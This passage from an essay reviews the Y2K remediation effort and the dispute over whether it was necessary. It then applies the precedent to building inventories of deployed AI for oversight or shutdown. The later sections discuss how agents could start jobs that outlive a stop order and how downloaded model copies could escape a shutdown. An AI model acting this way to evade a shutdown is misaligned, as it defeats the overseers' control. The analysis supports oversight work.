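Some repairs lasted only a year. Neumann's own mail system received a temporary fix for its two-digit years, which failed on 1 January 2001. On the same day, according to his list, 7-Eleven shops could not process credit cards. A travel booking system also began crediting January 2001 reservations to January 2000 accounts, which affected 200 agencies. Trains in Norway had stopped on 31 December, the 366th day of 2000. Neumann's short entries do not explain the last three failures, so they may not all have come from Y2K repairs.

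Windowing, which kept two-digit years and inferred the century from a cut-off year, delayed failures for much longer. The Senate committee warned in 2000 that repaired software could have trouble as its cut-off year approached. The table shows when three windows expire, and when a program that handles dates ten years ahead would first go wrong.

| Window | Years that it reads as 20xx | First year it misreads | First failure if the program looks ten years ahead |
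|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's example | 00 to 19 | 2020 | 2010 |
| The Y2K handbook for executives | 00 to 29 | 2030 | 2020 |
| Start-up software in some personal computers | 00 to 79 | 2080 | 2070 |

A cut-off of 20 gave programmers two decades to replace the software, and some of it was still running in 2020. Neumann attributes two failures at the start of that January to windowing. In Hamburg, 95 out of 120 trains of one type were still out of service on 2 January. In New York City, a software fault affected 14,000 parking meters. The attribution is plausible, but his list gives no technical details of either failure, and a program with an expiry date set for some other reason could have failed on the same day.

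If Neumann is right that programmers applied these windows in the 1990s, somebody had found the affected software before 2000 and chosen a repair with a known end date. In that case, the later failure was one of record-keeping. To prevent it, the owner needed an inventory that recorded the cut-off year and somebody who still consulted it 20 years later. The Air Force official who stopped updating the inventory after the rollover did so within four months.

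In other cases, no inventory from the 1990s could have helped. Thomas told Neumann about a product written after 2000 using a library of routines from before 2000. He thought the product might have a genuine windowing problem. It did not exist when organisations made their Y2K lists, but it could have inherited a cut-off from the older library. Thomas wrote in 2017 that nobody knew how many systems would fail as their windows ended. Any that still use the handbook's window will first misread the current year in January 2030.

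## The dispute over whether the effort was necessary

Almost everything kept working at the rollover. This could mean that programmers had repaired thousands of dangerous faults in time, or that there had never been many. Officials were quick to choose the first explanation. Two and a half hours before the rollover in Washington, the US Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, said the danger "was not hyped" (Nextgov 1999). Many other people chose the second. In a 2000 survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers, 63 percent thought Y2K had been mostly hype.

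Some invented probabilities show why the quiet rollover settled so little. Suppose a country that made all its repairs had a 90 percent chance of a quiet rollover if the threat was serious and a 99 percent chance if it was exaggerated. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should then raise their probability of exaggeration only from 50 to 52 percent after a quiet rollover. In a country that made no repairs, the chance of a quiet rollover might have been only 10 percent if the threat was serious, and still 99 percent if it was exaggerated. A quiet rollover there should raise the same person's probability from 50 to 91 percent.

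The dispute therefore depends heavily on whether the countries and firms that seemed to do little really did, and whether they had as much to lose as everyone else.

### Quiggin's case, and the faults that testers found

The Australian economist John Quiggin made the fullest case against the effort. He accepts that it prevented some relatively minor problems, but argues that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K compliance was wasted. In his view, organisations should have fixed systems only after they failed, except for a few mission-critical ones.

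He starts from the fact that software always has bugs and organisations are used to coping with them. Where a failure would be intolerable, engineers normally build an independent backup. Programmers also knew that date calculations were error-prone, so a competent designer would not make anything vital depend on them. Leap years had presumably caused date errors since the 1960s, yet nobody had heard of serious trouble. An embedded device that needed the right date would already have failed whenever somebody changed its battery.

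These are reasonable grounds for expecting few disasters, but there were exceptions. The smelter at Tiwai Point stopped on the last day of a leap year, three years before the rollover. Thomas lists several serious faults found before 2000. A fault in the field equipment that activated Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would have prevented them from firing. US Coast Guard testers found errors that would have made ships lose steering control. BP Exploration told its consultants that one error it found on its oil platforms justified its whole Y2K programme.

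Thomas's short entries omit how many systems the testers checked to find these faults. A broader claim comes from the US Department of State's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), an interview with John Koskinen of the President's Council. Koskinen said that Los Angeles County had checked thousands of systems and estimated that about 60 percent of its "intelligent systems" would have stopped. That rate cannot have applied to computers in general, or the many small firms that did nothing would have come to a halt. The county's systems may have been unusually old and dependent on dates, or its staff may have counted any date fault as a stoppage.

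Nathan Williams, a programmer who worked for eight months in 1999 at a firm that audited code for Y2K faults, described what he found in a comment on *The misallocation of scepticism* (2006), a blog post by Quiggin. He saw about 10,000 separate date bugs, mostly from large business applications. Many came from repairs in which programmers had chosen inconsistent cut-off years for windowing. Most of the bugs would not have crashed a computer, and he concluded that Y2K bugs were "still just noise" compared with all the other bugs in software. His recollection supports both sides of the dispute, since there were many faults but most were mild.

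### What the quiet of 1999 could predict

Quiggin also argued that people could have predicted the outcome. Gartner Group had forecast that 35 percent of Y2K problems would occur during 1999, about 10 percent on 1 January 2000 and 55 percent during the rest of that year. This implied nearly twice as many failures from the rollover onwards as in 1999. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, although many organisations, some of them badly prepared, had already begun their 2000 financial year. Quiggin applied the forecast ratio to that record, so his best estimate for 2000 was zero such failures, even without further repairs.

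A count of zero does not mean that the expected number was zero. If the expected number of reported critical failures worldwide in 1999 had been three, there would still have been a 5 percent chance of seeing none. On Gartner's ratio, the expected number for 2000 would then have been between five and six, which is still far fewer than the pessimists predicted.

The objection that 1999 tested the wrong faults is stronger. The early failures were in programs that processed future dates, while faulty clocks would cause no trouble until midnight on 31 December. Gartner's own forecast, which the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reprinted, shows a separate spike in embedded-system failures at the rollover. GAO had also told agencies to consider expected failure dates when ranking their repairs, so some of the quiet in 1999 was probably due to repairs too.

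The final report of the President's Council, in a passage Quiggin quotes, cites surveys in which over 70 percent of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches before the rollover. The public had heard of almost none of them. This counters the claim that the faults were imaginary, but it also supports Quiggin's argument for fix on failure because, as the Council acknowledged, these companies had shown that most Y2K problems could be fixed without inconveniencing anybody.

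Even if the evidence was decisive by the middle of 1999, as Quiggin thought, most of the money had already been spent. IDC estimated in October 1999 that 70 percent of US spending on Y2K came before 1999, 25 percent during that year and 5 percent afterwards. Assuming spending was even through 1999, stopping all work in the middle of the year would have saved half of that year's spending and all of the later spending, or about 18 percent of the total. Quiggin has to rely on his general points about how organisations cope with bugs to show that the earlier spending was unnecessary.

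The two sides could interpret the same event differently. For example, the GPS week counter rolled over in August 1999, and little went wrong. In a discussion under Quiggin's *Y2K: Apocalypse averted or pointless panic?*, written 25 years after the rollover, a reader remarked that the GPS engineers had fortunately not taken Quiggin's advice. Quiggin replied that the smooth result had supported the sceptics, but he also agreed that fixing GPS had been important.

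### Blame, lawsuits and the pressure to check everything

If most of the work was unnecessary, we need to explain why so many capable managers paid for it. Quiggin thinks they were mostly responding to how they would be blamed. In his view, consultants amplified an existing concern but did not trick the managers.

A manager who proposed fixing systems only after they failed would get modest credit for saving money, but would be blamed if any system broke down in early 2000, whether or not a date had caused it. Having everything checked carried almost no risk for the manager, because a quiet rollover would look like success. The threat of lawsuits strengthened the incentive to check everything, especially in the United States. A jury could easily understand the two-digit year problem, and a company that had knowingly left it unfixed would have been hard to defend.

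Koskinen described much the same pressure when he defended the effort. He told the State Department's interviewer that if an executive's company had suffered a major failure in the first week of January, it would not have been acceptable to answer, "Look how much money I saved".

The National Research Council's *Managing ICT Risk* (2007) reports that technical managers in the US Air Force were used to living with some risk of failure, while senior leaders wanted none. A member of an Air Mobility Command review board tried to explain to superiors that some systems were riskier than others, and was told, "Any risk at all, forget it." Staff at one base spent months on an inventory that included whether a Toyota Land Cruiser was compliant, and another base received enquiries about refrigerators and sprinklers. One interviewee said they had wasted 10 months of their life.

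The Y2K Act of July 1999, which Congress passed to discourage frivolous lawsuits, may have added to the paperwork. To use one of its defences, a defendant had to produce signed logs or other evidence of a good-faith effort to prevent the failure. A record of having checked the refrigerator could therefore help a defendant in court even if the check had no practical use.

Some people inside government shared Quiggin's complaint. Tom Giammo, a former associate director at GAO, said in Nextgov's *Lessons learned* that there had been "a total breakdown" in risk management and that agencies had acted on emotion. Thomas defends the effort but admits that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to make sales, and that others did so to get people's attention.

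Blame explains differences between countries less well. Quiggin thinks English-speaking countries spent more partly because of their legal systems. But Sweden spent the most per telephone line of the 50 countries in the International Y2K Cooperation Center's index, and some analysts cited by the Senate committee found that Denmark and the Netherlands spent as much per person as the United States. Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands are not English-speaking and do not share the common-law tradition that Quiggin has in mind. Their heavy use of computers is a simpler explanation for their spending.

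Insurers' caution also suggests that more than blame was involved. Robin Guenier, the director of Britain's Taskforce 2000, points out in *Y2K aftermath* (2000) that no insurer would cover Y2K failures except on conditions that were nearly impossible to meet. Insurers price risk for a living and could have made a lot of money from this one, so they evidently did not know that it was small.

### Italy

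Italy was the sceptics' best example, because it was a rich country that had started late. Members of Congress had named it as a worry, along with China and Russia. Its official Y2K committee first met in February 1999. The committee's head, Enrico Bettinelli, estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was and that 20 percent thought it a serious problem, though these estimates are hard to reconcile. In November, Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year.

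Very little happened when the year 2000 began. The International Y2K Cooperation Center's *IY2KCC Summary Report on Y2K Glitches Experienced Worldwide* (2000) has one entry for Italy, about date problems that staff had already solved at courthouses in Naples and Venice.

Defenders of the effort said countries that did little to prepare were less dependent on computers. Quiggin calls this absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere, even if the United States had more. He adds that if old mainframe programs were the main danger, countries with the oldest systems should have had the worst problems.

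The better reply is that Italy did quite a lot, spending about $2.5 billion in 1999, roughly half as much per telephone line as the United States spent that year. Guenier says the Italian and Spanish governments were less publicly active than the British and American ones, but their large companies treated Y2K as a global problem and worked on it. His organisation had been telling people to stay out of Italy four months earlier, so he presumably learned this late or had not given it much weight.

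Foreign companies also helped. Motorola's $225 million Y2K budget included repairs at its overseas factories, according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*. The Senate committee thought observers had underestimated both this kind of help and how much repair work was done in the last two months of 1999. It had no measurements of either, and it offered these explanations only after its own forecasts proved too gloomy.

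Late starters could also use what others had learned. Koskinen's favourite example was lifts, which everybody assumed were at risk two or three years before the rollover. About a year of testing showed that they generally were not, so a country that began in 1999 could skip them. In mid-1999, the US chemical industry's association and the Environmental Protection Agency published a brochure listing which systems in a chemical plant were at risk and how to fix them. An article in The Conversation similarly argues that companies released their software patches worldwide, which protected people who had made no preparations.

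Quiggin replied that if countries could rely on other people's results, checking vast numbers of devices one by one could not have been crucial. He also asked why, if Italy could wait and copy, Australia did not do the same.

His first answer is good, at least for the later part of the effort. Once testers had established that a type of device was safe, an office in Sydney had little more reason to test its own than an office in Milan did. His second answer holds only for a country that can count on others to go first. If everybody had waited, there would have been no brochure and no cheap repair tools. Koskinen also thought the major banks, with millions of lines of code to repair, could never have finished if they had started in early 1999.

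The single entry for Italy is weak evidence of how many faults the country had. The same list mentions 87 glitches in Sweden and 47 in Japan, both of which had thorough reporting systems. These counts probably reflect how hard each government looked for faults, since taken literally they would suggest that Sweden's heavy spending had caused failures. A national blackout in Italy would have been impossible to hide, though, so we can be confident that nothing of that size occurred.

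Italy's experience is therefore good evidence that a country could avoid serious disruption without a long public campaign and without spending at the American rate. If the United States had matched Italy's spending per telephone line in 1999, it would have spent about $17 billion less that year. It could not have saved that full amount, because Italy was using tools and test results that Americans had already paid for. Italy also did repair its critical systems, so its experience does not show what would have happened if it had done nothing.

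### Countries that did even less

Quiggin writes that eastern Europe and the less developed countries almost entirely ignored the problem, and that by the time midnight approached New York, eastern Europe was evidently unaffected. If "unaffected" means that the lights stayed on, he is right. But the Cooperation Center's list includes many failures in lightly prepared countries, where people often carried on by hand:

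- At a power station at Ekibastuz in Kazakhstan, which had no money to replace its non-compliant computers, staff had been running the equipment manually since 1 January. Each power unit had 250 devices to control.
- The city of Harare's financial system failed.
- Ministries in Zambia used a financial package that took the year to be 1983. By early February they had not yet run their January accounts.
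- In Gambia, officials processed income tax manually because nobody had repaired the system.

In these cases, real faults did limited damage because each organisation still had people who could do the work on paper. Koskinen said that many power and telephone systems in developing countries were analog, with gauges instead of digital readouts, and so had little at risk. John Hamre of the Defense Department admitted that Pentagon analysts might have assumed that the rest of the world did things the way Americans did.

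IDC nevertheless used such countries to estimate how much the rest of the world had overspent. Barton's *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers* reports an IDC estimate of $70 billion worldwide. Accountancy Age gives a range of $66 to $76 billion, including up to $41 billion in the United States, and quotes the leader of the IDC team saying they had looked at the impact in "countries like Russia, Bulgaria, and Vietnam". Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, objected that those economies depended far less on technology. His objection is sound, because a bank in Hanoi that can keep its books by hand for a week is a poor guide to what a bank in New York needs.

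*Execs back Y2K spending all the way* (Hoffman and King, 2000) reports a weaker reply to IDC, from the Y2K expert Leon Kappelman. He compared the $41 billion with the normal rate of waste in computing, where about 25 percent of projects deliver nothing. Because 25 percent of IDC's worldwide spending figure would be almost $71 billion, he concluded that Y2K had been less wasteful than usual. But he was comparing American waste with worldwide spending. IDC's final figure for American spending was $134 billion, so the waste would be 31 percent, which is worse than his normal rate. IDC's worldwide figures do give a rate slightly below 25 percent, but an average or lower rate of waste would not show that the work was necessary.

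### Small businesses in the United States

American small businesses make a better comparison in one respect, because they had the same legal system, power supply and telephone network as the large firms that spent heavily. In late 1998, about two-fifths of them knew about the problem but did not plan to act before 2000. Officials expected trouble, and on 2 January, after the first quiet day, Koskinen told the Los Angeles Times that most of the businesses still at risk employed five or fewer people (*U.S. Declares Y2K Rollover a Success*, 2000).

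Few people reported the expected trouble. The President's Council cautioned that firms of any size tend not to report problems they fix quickly, and that the government had no regular way of hearing from more than 23 million small companies. Quiggin replied that the Council was describing a case of fix on failure working. If a shop's accounts program broke on Monday and the owner had it running again by Wednesday, the owner was inconvenienced for two days but saved the price of a consultant.

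This is Quiggin's strongest comparison. Millions of firms did little to prepare, and there was no wave of closures. Even if most failures went unreported, people would have noticed mass bankruptcies.

But waiting was less harmful for small firms than for large ones. A small firm often used a standard package and could get a patch from the company that made it. Its owner could write invoices by hand in the meantime, as Guenier points out. A large bank ran programs its own staff had written decades earlier, and nobody else could supply a patch. Small firms also benefited from other people's repairs. A shop could keep trading with a broken accounts program because its bank, electricity company and suppliers were all working.

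So the comparison supports fix on failure for simple systems that people can replace or do without for a few days. It gives little evidence of what would have happened if the bank had waited too.

Some small firms took a sensible middle course. Michael Sullivan, who managed computing at one, described his preparations in a comment on Quiggin's 2006 post. He bought a couple of books, spent about a day auditing the mission-critical systems, and arranged to be fully stocked at the start of the year. He planned to fix anything else only if it failed. This cost almost nothing, but he had to know what systems the company had and which ones it could not do without.

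Schools offer a similar comparison. Democracy Now!'s *The Y2K Crisis That Didn't Happen* reports that in October 1999 the government said over a third of public school districts were not ready. Quiggin counts schools among those that escaped unharmed, but nobody seems to have checked afterwards how the unready districts fared.

### Real faults, critical systems and checking everything

Much of the argument makes no progress because people treat three claims as one: that the faults were real, that critical systems needed work before 2000, and that it was worth checking everything. Defenders prove the first with a list of bugs and assume the other two. Sceptics cite an unnecessary check, such as testing a microwave oven for compliance, and conclude that the whole effort was a fraud.

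The faults were real. Quiggin never denied it, and the tests, code audits and early failures leave no room for doubt.

There is also strong evidence that critical systems needed work, although nobody could test this directly. Koskinen said that if all work had stopped two years before the rollover, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January and payroll systems would have failed. He had run the national effort, so he had an interest in defending it. But his claim is plausible, because banks and payroll offices constantly calculate with dates and had needed years to repair their programs. A director at the medical device maker Medtronic told Hoffman and King that without the $26 million it had spent, "we wouldn't be taking orders or shipping products".

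Fix on failure is a bad policy for such systems for two further reasons. Many organisations would have needed repairs in the same week and, as a commenter on Quiggin's 2006 post pointed out, they would all have been bidding for the same few COBOL programmers. Somebody also has to notice a failure before fixing it. The Sheffield hospital that used PathLAN was in effect following fix on failure, and it took more than four months to discover that anything was wrong.

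Each remaining system is worth checking if the check costs less than the chance of a fault multiplied by the extra loss from letting it fail. The figures below are invented, except for 0.4 percent, which is the more likely reading of Kraft's results for its controllers.

| System | Cost of checking and early repair | Chance of a serious fault | Extra loss if it fails in use | Average loss from waiting |
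|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office microwave | $50 | 0.001% | $100 | A tenth of a cent |
| Small shop's invoicing program | $1,000 | 20% | $2,000 | $400 |
| Controller on a food production line | $500 | 0.4% | $500,000 | $2,000 |
| Bank's payment system | $20 million | 90% | $1 billion | $900 million |

On these numbers, the owners should check the controller and the payment system but not the other two. The shop's program is 50 times as likely to be faulty as the controller, but its failure would do so little harm that waiting is cheaper than checking. Checking the controller is worthwhile if a failure would cost more than $125,000.

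In 1996 nobody could have filled in the third column. The best defence of the early, wide-ranging tests is that somebody had to find out that lifts were safe before anybody could stop worrying about them. This defence is much weaker for testing the ten-thousandth similar device in late 1999, when the expected failure rate for chips had already fallen sharply. A small risk remained even then, because manufacturers sometimes changed parts without changing the model name. That risk may have justified the extra tests for a hospital or a refinery, but it did not justify them for an office refrigerator.

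Guenier writes that he knew of no major organisation that scaled its project down as it learned more. He takes this as a sign that the uncertainty lasted to the end. Quiggin's account of blame also predicts that organisations would not scale down, since no manager stood to gain by stopping early.

### Official verdicts and side benefits

The Senate committee concluded in February 2000 that the level of effort had been justified and the spending necessary, because testimony and research in 1998 and early 1999 had convinced it that the risks of inaction were too dire. This is a fair judgement about what was sensible at the time, but it leaves open whether all of the roughly $100 billion was needed. The committee did not try to separate useful spending from waste.

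Nobody else in government did so. Quiggin complains that Australia reported on an estimated A$12 billion of spending in a self-congratulatory 17-page document that did not try to weigh costs against benefits. The final report of the President's Council ran to about 30 pages without its appendixes and mostly summarized the Council's activities. The International Y2K Cooperation Center wrote that the full extent of the threat would never be known, because people had dealt with its most critical parts.

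The people who had spent the money thought it was justified. Hoffman and King asked a dozen executives and computer managers whether American companies had overspent, and got "a resounding 'no'". *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, a column for programmers, guessed that 99 percent of the money spent on fixes was well spent, because a repair is wasted only if nobody uses the system again. That may be true of repairs, but searching and testing made up most of the cost, and much of that work was on systems that turned out to be fine.

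Officials also pointed to side benefits. The UK Government titled its report *Modernising Government in Action: Realising the Benefits of Y2K*. The Senate committee found that many organisations had documented their old systems for the first time, and that the US Postal Service had completely renovated its information systems. New York Presbyterian Hospital checked more than 57,000 biomedical devices and discarded many of them. Koskinen estimated that federal agencies had replaced old systems with modern ones in 20 to 25 percent of cases.

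These benefits are easy to overstate. Where an agency would soon have replaced a system anyway, the Y2K work only brought the benefit and the cost forward. An agency could also have made an inventory without testing equipment such as air conditioning for date errors. The side benefits make the total cost look less wasteful, but they are poor evidence that the date checks were necessary.

### Y2K spending and the value of companies

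In *Value Implications of Investments in Information Technology*, Anderson, Banker and Ravindran (2006) tried to measure what companies gained from their Y2K spending. The SEC had told listed companies to disclose their Y2K costs, which gave the researchers an unusually clear record of technology spending at the thousand largest US companies by revenue (the Fortune 1000). They compared this spending with each company's stock market value and later earnings.

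The basic model in this line of work is a regression:

market value = a + b × book value + c × earnings + d × Y2K spending

Book value is roughly what the company's assets are worth in its accounts. The number d is the extra market value that goes with one more dollar of Y2K spending, for companies with the same book value and earnings. If investors thought the money had been wasted, d should be zero or negative.

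The researchers found that companies that spent more on Y2K work were worth more, on average. The link was strongest in industries where computing was changing how companies did business. In those industries, companies that spent more also had higher earnings later. The researchers attributed this to managers using the deadline to replace old systems with ones that could connect their companies to customers and suppliers. They also tested the idea that a company gained less when its competitors spent heavily too, and found no support for it.

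The size of the effect is a reason for caution. In the researchers' earlier work on 476 of these companies, each dollar of Y2K spending was associated with about $62 of market value in March 1999 and about $27 a year later, after technology shares had begun to fall. At the higher rate, the $24 million that the Minneapolis utility Northern States Power spent on Y2K would correspond to almost $1.5 billion of market value. Date repairs cannot have been worth that much. More probably, well-run companies with good prospects also bought ambitious new systems and reported them as Y2K costs. The researchers used statistical methods to allow for some of this, but they could not assign spending to companies at random.

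The study is decent evidence against the claim that large companies wasted their money. It doesn't show whether the date faults were dangerous, because a company could have profited from its new systems even if the old ones would have worked perfectly in 2000. It also covers only large listed companies, while Quiggin's best evidence concerns small ones.

### Quiggin's view after 25 years

In his retrospective, Quiggin writes that hardly anybody has changed their mind, which he attributes partly to people's different experiences. Programmers in large organisations remember a huge effort that fixed plenty of bugs. Quiggin sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports and working papers and had no date-critical systems, but it was still advised to check everything, including whether the microwave ovens were compliant.

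Several readers who had worked on Y2K disagreed with him. One had written software for pathology laboratories and had found faults that would have affected companies serving millions of patients in Queensland. Blood samples spoil, so a laboratory that lost a few days would have faced an urgent backlog as well as missing results. Another had found no faults but explained that the tedious checking continued because a team could examine a hundred modules without finding anything, and the fault in the next one might be trivial or far-reaching.

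Quiggin answered that remediation had been a success for big organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates. He had already exempted such systems from fix on failure in 2004, so this was not a new concession. He also now says that the official American report concluded that fix on failure had been right for small businesses. In the passage he quoted in 2004, however, the Council said only that most problems could be fixed quietly, and he drew the conclusion himself.

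He still complains that there was almost no peer-reviewed research on how serious the problem was or on what the alternatives would have cost. When he made this point in 2006, a reader named Luis Villa replied that such research had hardly been possible, because each owner of old software had to audit its own code for problems and most of that code was private.

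## What the precedent implies for finding deployed AI

Someone might want a list of every AI system in use, either to oversee the systems or to shut them down. A regulator who does not know which employers use AI to rank job applicants cannot check whether anyone has tested it. If a widely used model turned out to be dangerous, a government or the model's owner might need to stop every copy and know that none was still running.

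Oversight can tolerate gaps in an inventory better than a shutdown can. A regulator who knows about 90 percent of deployed AI systems can do most of the job, unless the missing tenth are the riskiest, whereas a shutdown that reaches 90 percent leaves a tenth running. The Y2K search was closer to oversight in this respect, because most of the devices it missed had no date fault and did no harm.

### How writers have compared AI with Y2K

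Several writers compared AI with Y2K in 2026, often because of new models that find security flaws in software, such as Anthropic's Mythos. Dash's *Y2K 2.0* (2026) argues that these models force every organisation to update its systems at once, as Y2K did. Cloud Security Alliance's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is Here* agrees that this is a Y2K-level moment, and attributes the success of the Y2K effort to a hard deadline and national resources. Semafor's *Anthropic’s Mythos won’t solve the cybersecurity crisis* (2026) adds that the Y2K effort was meant to prevent a breakdown, while cyber defences have already broken down.

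These comparisons treat AI as the tool that finds faults, but a few writers come closer to the problem of finding AI systems themselves. TechRadar's *AI and the ghosts of tech booms past* advises organisations to learn where they already use AI, what data and systems it can access, and whether they could respond if something went wrong. Lowenstein Sandler's *The New Year’s Resolution*, a law firm's advice to clients, likens today's AI to the systems of the late 1990s, which firms connected before they understood them.

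Writers also disagree about whether Y2K is an example to follow. The online essay *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment* treats Y2K as a success that people working on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) can learn from. The political blogger Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, accepts that the bug was real but thinks fear caused a spending frenzy that companies are now repeating with AI. This is the old dispute over whether the work was worth the money, and it has little bearing on whether a search could find everything.

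In a personal blog post, *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, Bryan (2026) points out that Y2K had a known date and that programmers knew how to fix it. Nobody wanted the bug either, whereas millions of people are deliberately making AI more powerful. The lack of a known fix matters less for an inventory, but the search is harder without a date and when owners want the systems being searched for.

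### The two searches on six points

The table below compares the search for date-dependent systems with the search for deployed AI, not the dangers each poses. The comparison is an inference from the Y2K record and recent audits of AI inventories, not a published finding.

| | Y2K search | Search for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one item | A program, system or device, with disputed boundaries | A model, a product, an account, a running copy or a use |
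| Recognisable trace | Dates in code and data | None that all AI systems share |
| Speed of change | Mostly old systems that changed slowly | New uses every month, and AI features that arrive in updates |
| Copying | Only when people installed a program | People can copy model files, and some AI systems can start other programs |
| Owners' interest in reporting | Strong within the firm, weaker towards outsiders | Often weak, because an entry can bring rules or a stop |
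| Deadline | 1 January 2000, which nobody could move | Only dates that governments set and can change |

Air Force units had trouble deciding where one system ended and the next began, and those boundaries are harder to draw with AI. Suppose an agency pays for a chatbot that runs as thousands of copies on the supplier's servers, and 10,000 employees use it for 50 kinds of task. The agency could count one product, 50 uses, 10,000 accounts or thousands of running copies.

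OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells US agencies to count "use cases", specific scenarios in which AI helps an agency do its work, but people still disagree about the total. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), describes a single inventory entry for a model that selects tax returns for audit. The IRS had developed the model for research, and two other business units were now using it to look for tax noncompliance. GAO thought these uses should have more than one entry, but IRS officials disagreed because all the uses had a similar goal.

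Use cases are a sensible unit for oversight, since a model that is harmless in one office may be risky in another. They are less useful for a shutdown, because an engineer might end a hundred use cases by switching off one model, or have to visit several places to end a single use case.

Y2K searchers knew what to look for in code and data because almost every faulty system handled dates. AI systems share no such feature. A model on its owner's computers leaves signs, such as very large files and heavy use of specialised chips. But a program that relies on a supplier's model may contain only a few lines that send text to a web address and receive an answer. If a contractor runs the program, the customer may not even have those lines to search.

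The IRS used the company ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, but IRS officials told GAO they had not known that ID.me was using AI. The agency could search its contracts for words such as "AI", but procurement officials warned that contracts describe the results an agency wants, not the technology. A search for names missed the field WS-HOLD in the COBOL example for much the same reason. An official who had tried keyword searches still thought they were feasible. The IRS also owns software that can use AI to search the full text of its contracts, and has listed it in its AI inventory.

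Organisations also add AI systems faster than they added software in the 1990s. The IRS started 84 of the 126 use cases on its June 2025 list within the previous three years. An update can add AI features to products an organisation already owns, without a new contract. Definitions also change. Under federal guidance, agencies had to list every regression model, a common statistical method, in 2023 but not in 2024, so an agency could shorten its list without switching anything off.

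Date-dependent programs spread only when people installed them, while some AI systems can start other software themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It includes only agents that could choose their own tools and make changes on a computer. With the right permissions, such an agent could schedule a job on another machine or call a second AI service, and that work might continue after somebody had stopped the agent. Copying a large model would be harder because it requires the model's files and powerful hardware. An inventory used for a shutdown would need to record each system and what it had started.

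Owners had a strong reason to find their own Y2K faults, because a failure would hurt them. Their reasons for silence, such as lawsuits and lost customers, mostly affected what they told outsiders. An AI owner usually wants to keep the system running, but reporting it may lead to testing requirements or an order to stop. US agencies had until April 2026 to make "high-impact" uses meet minimum safety practices or stop them. Several agencies changed their inventories around that date, and some removed the high-impact label, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The agencies may have had good reasons, but Air Force units had also changed labels when money or extra duties depended on them.

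Governments can set a deadline for reporting AI, but they can also postpone it, as the EU has done. The Y2K deadline could not be postponed, and it tested the inventory and repair work because any remaining date fault took effect at midnight, whether or not anyone had listed the system. A reporting deadline for AI provides no such test, because unlisted systems do not fail when it passes.

### What happens to a system that nobody finds

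A missed Y2K fault usually caused a visible problem, and the owner could then repair it. An AI system that searchers miss in a shutdown usually keeps working, so its users have no reason to complain. This is probably the most important difference between the two searches.

Some Y2K faults, such as the one in PathLAN, gave no obvious sign. Some unlisted AI systems depend on a supplier's model and would stop working if the supplier switched it off, even if nobody had found them. Every product that relied on the model would lose its AI functions, and users would notice. Computer staff sometimes deliberately switch off a machine of unknown purpose to see who complains, which they call a "scream test".

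Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that control access to those models could therefore stop most of these agents without asking customers for an inventory. Y2K had no equivalent central control, since every owner had to repair or replace its own systems.

A supplier could not switch off a model whose files people had already downloaded to their own computers. A scream test, which finds users by switching a system off and waiting for complaints, would therefore miss these copies. Searchers would have to find each one, and some owners might hide theirs.

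Suppose there are 10,000 systems, and a search has the same independent chance of missing each one. For Y2K, only faulty systems matter, and the table uses a fault rate of 0.4 percent, the more likely reading of Kraft's results. For the shutdown, the table assumes that every missed system keeps running.

| Chance of missing each system | Systems missed, on average | Y2K faults among them | AI systems still running | Chance that no AI system still runs |
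|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 4 | 1,000 | Almost zero |
| 1% | 100 | 0.4 | 100 | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.04 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 90% |

A search that finds 99 percent of systems would be excellent for Y2K, missing less than one fault on average, but it would leave about 100 AI systems running. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all of them, the searchers could miss only about one system in 100,000. In practice, missed systems would tend to cluster, for example where a whole department had failed to report. For the same average number of missed systems, clustering would raise the chance of missing none, but probably not enough to make a 1 percent miss rate acceptable.

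The requirement is less strict if only some systems matter. A government that wanted to stop one dangerous model could ignore spam filters and map software. It would still need to find nearly all of the systems that do matter, and no Y2K inventory offers evidence that a search based on owners' reports can do that.

### The US government's lists of AI uses

Federal agencies have the most closely audited AI inventories. A December 2020 executive order first required them, Congress made the requirement law two years later, and OMB sets the rules each year.

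The 2025 rules cover AI that an agency is developing, testing or using, or has recently retired, including AI inside other products and AI supplied by contractors. They leave out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most basic and applied research. Defense influenced the federal Y2K totals more than any other agency, so an exclusion like this can leave out a lot.

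OMB also judged it "impracticable" to list every use of commercial AI individually. Instead, OMB lists 20 common uses, such as sorting email, writing first drafts, generating code and unlocking phones, and an agency reports each only once unless a use is high-impact. FedScoop quotes an OMB official, Eric Ueland, as saying that more than three-quarters of large agencies had deployed at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. So the published total probably leaves out most of the times federal staff use AI.

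Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) lists 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies for 2025, up 105 percent from 1,757 in 2024. FedScoop puts the increase at nearly 70 percent, which would make the 2024 total about 2,100. The two outlets may have used different versions of the 2024 data. Sources also differ on the number of agencies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts only 41 that submitted use cases in 2025, up from 21 in 2023. The other 15 may have submitted only common commercial uses or a statement that they had no AI, but this is a guess.

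About half of the entries describe AI that an agency was using. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives 1,818 deployed or pilot uses. Agencies had retired about 325 uses, roughly 9 percent of the list, and most of the rest were still in development.

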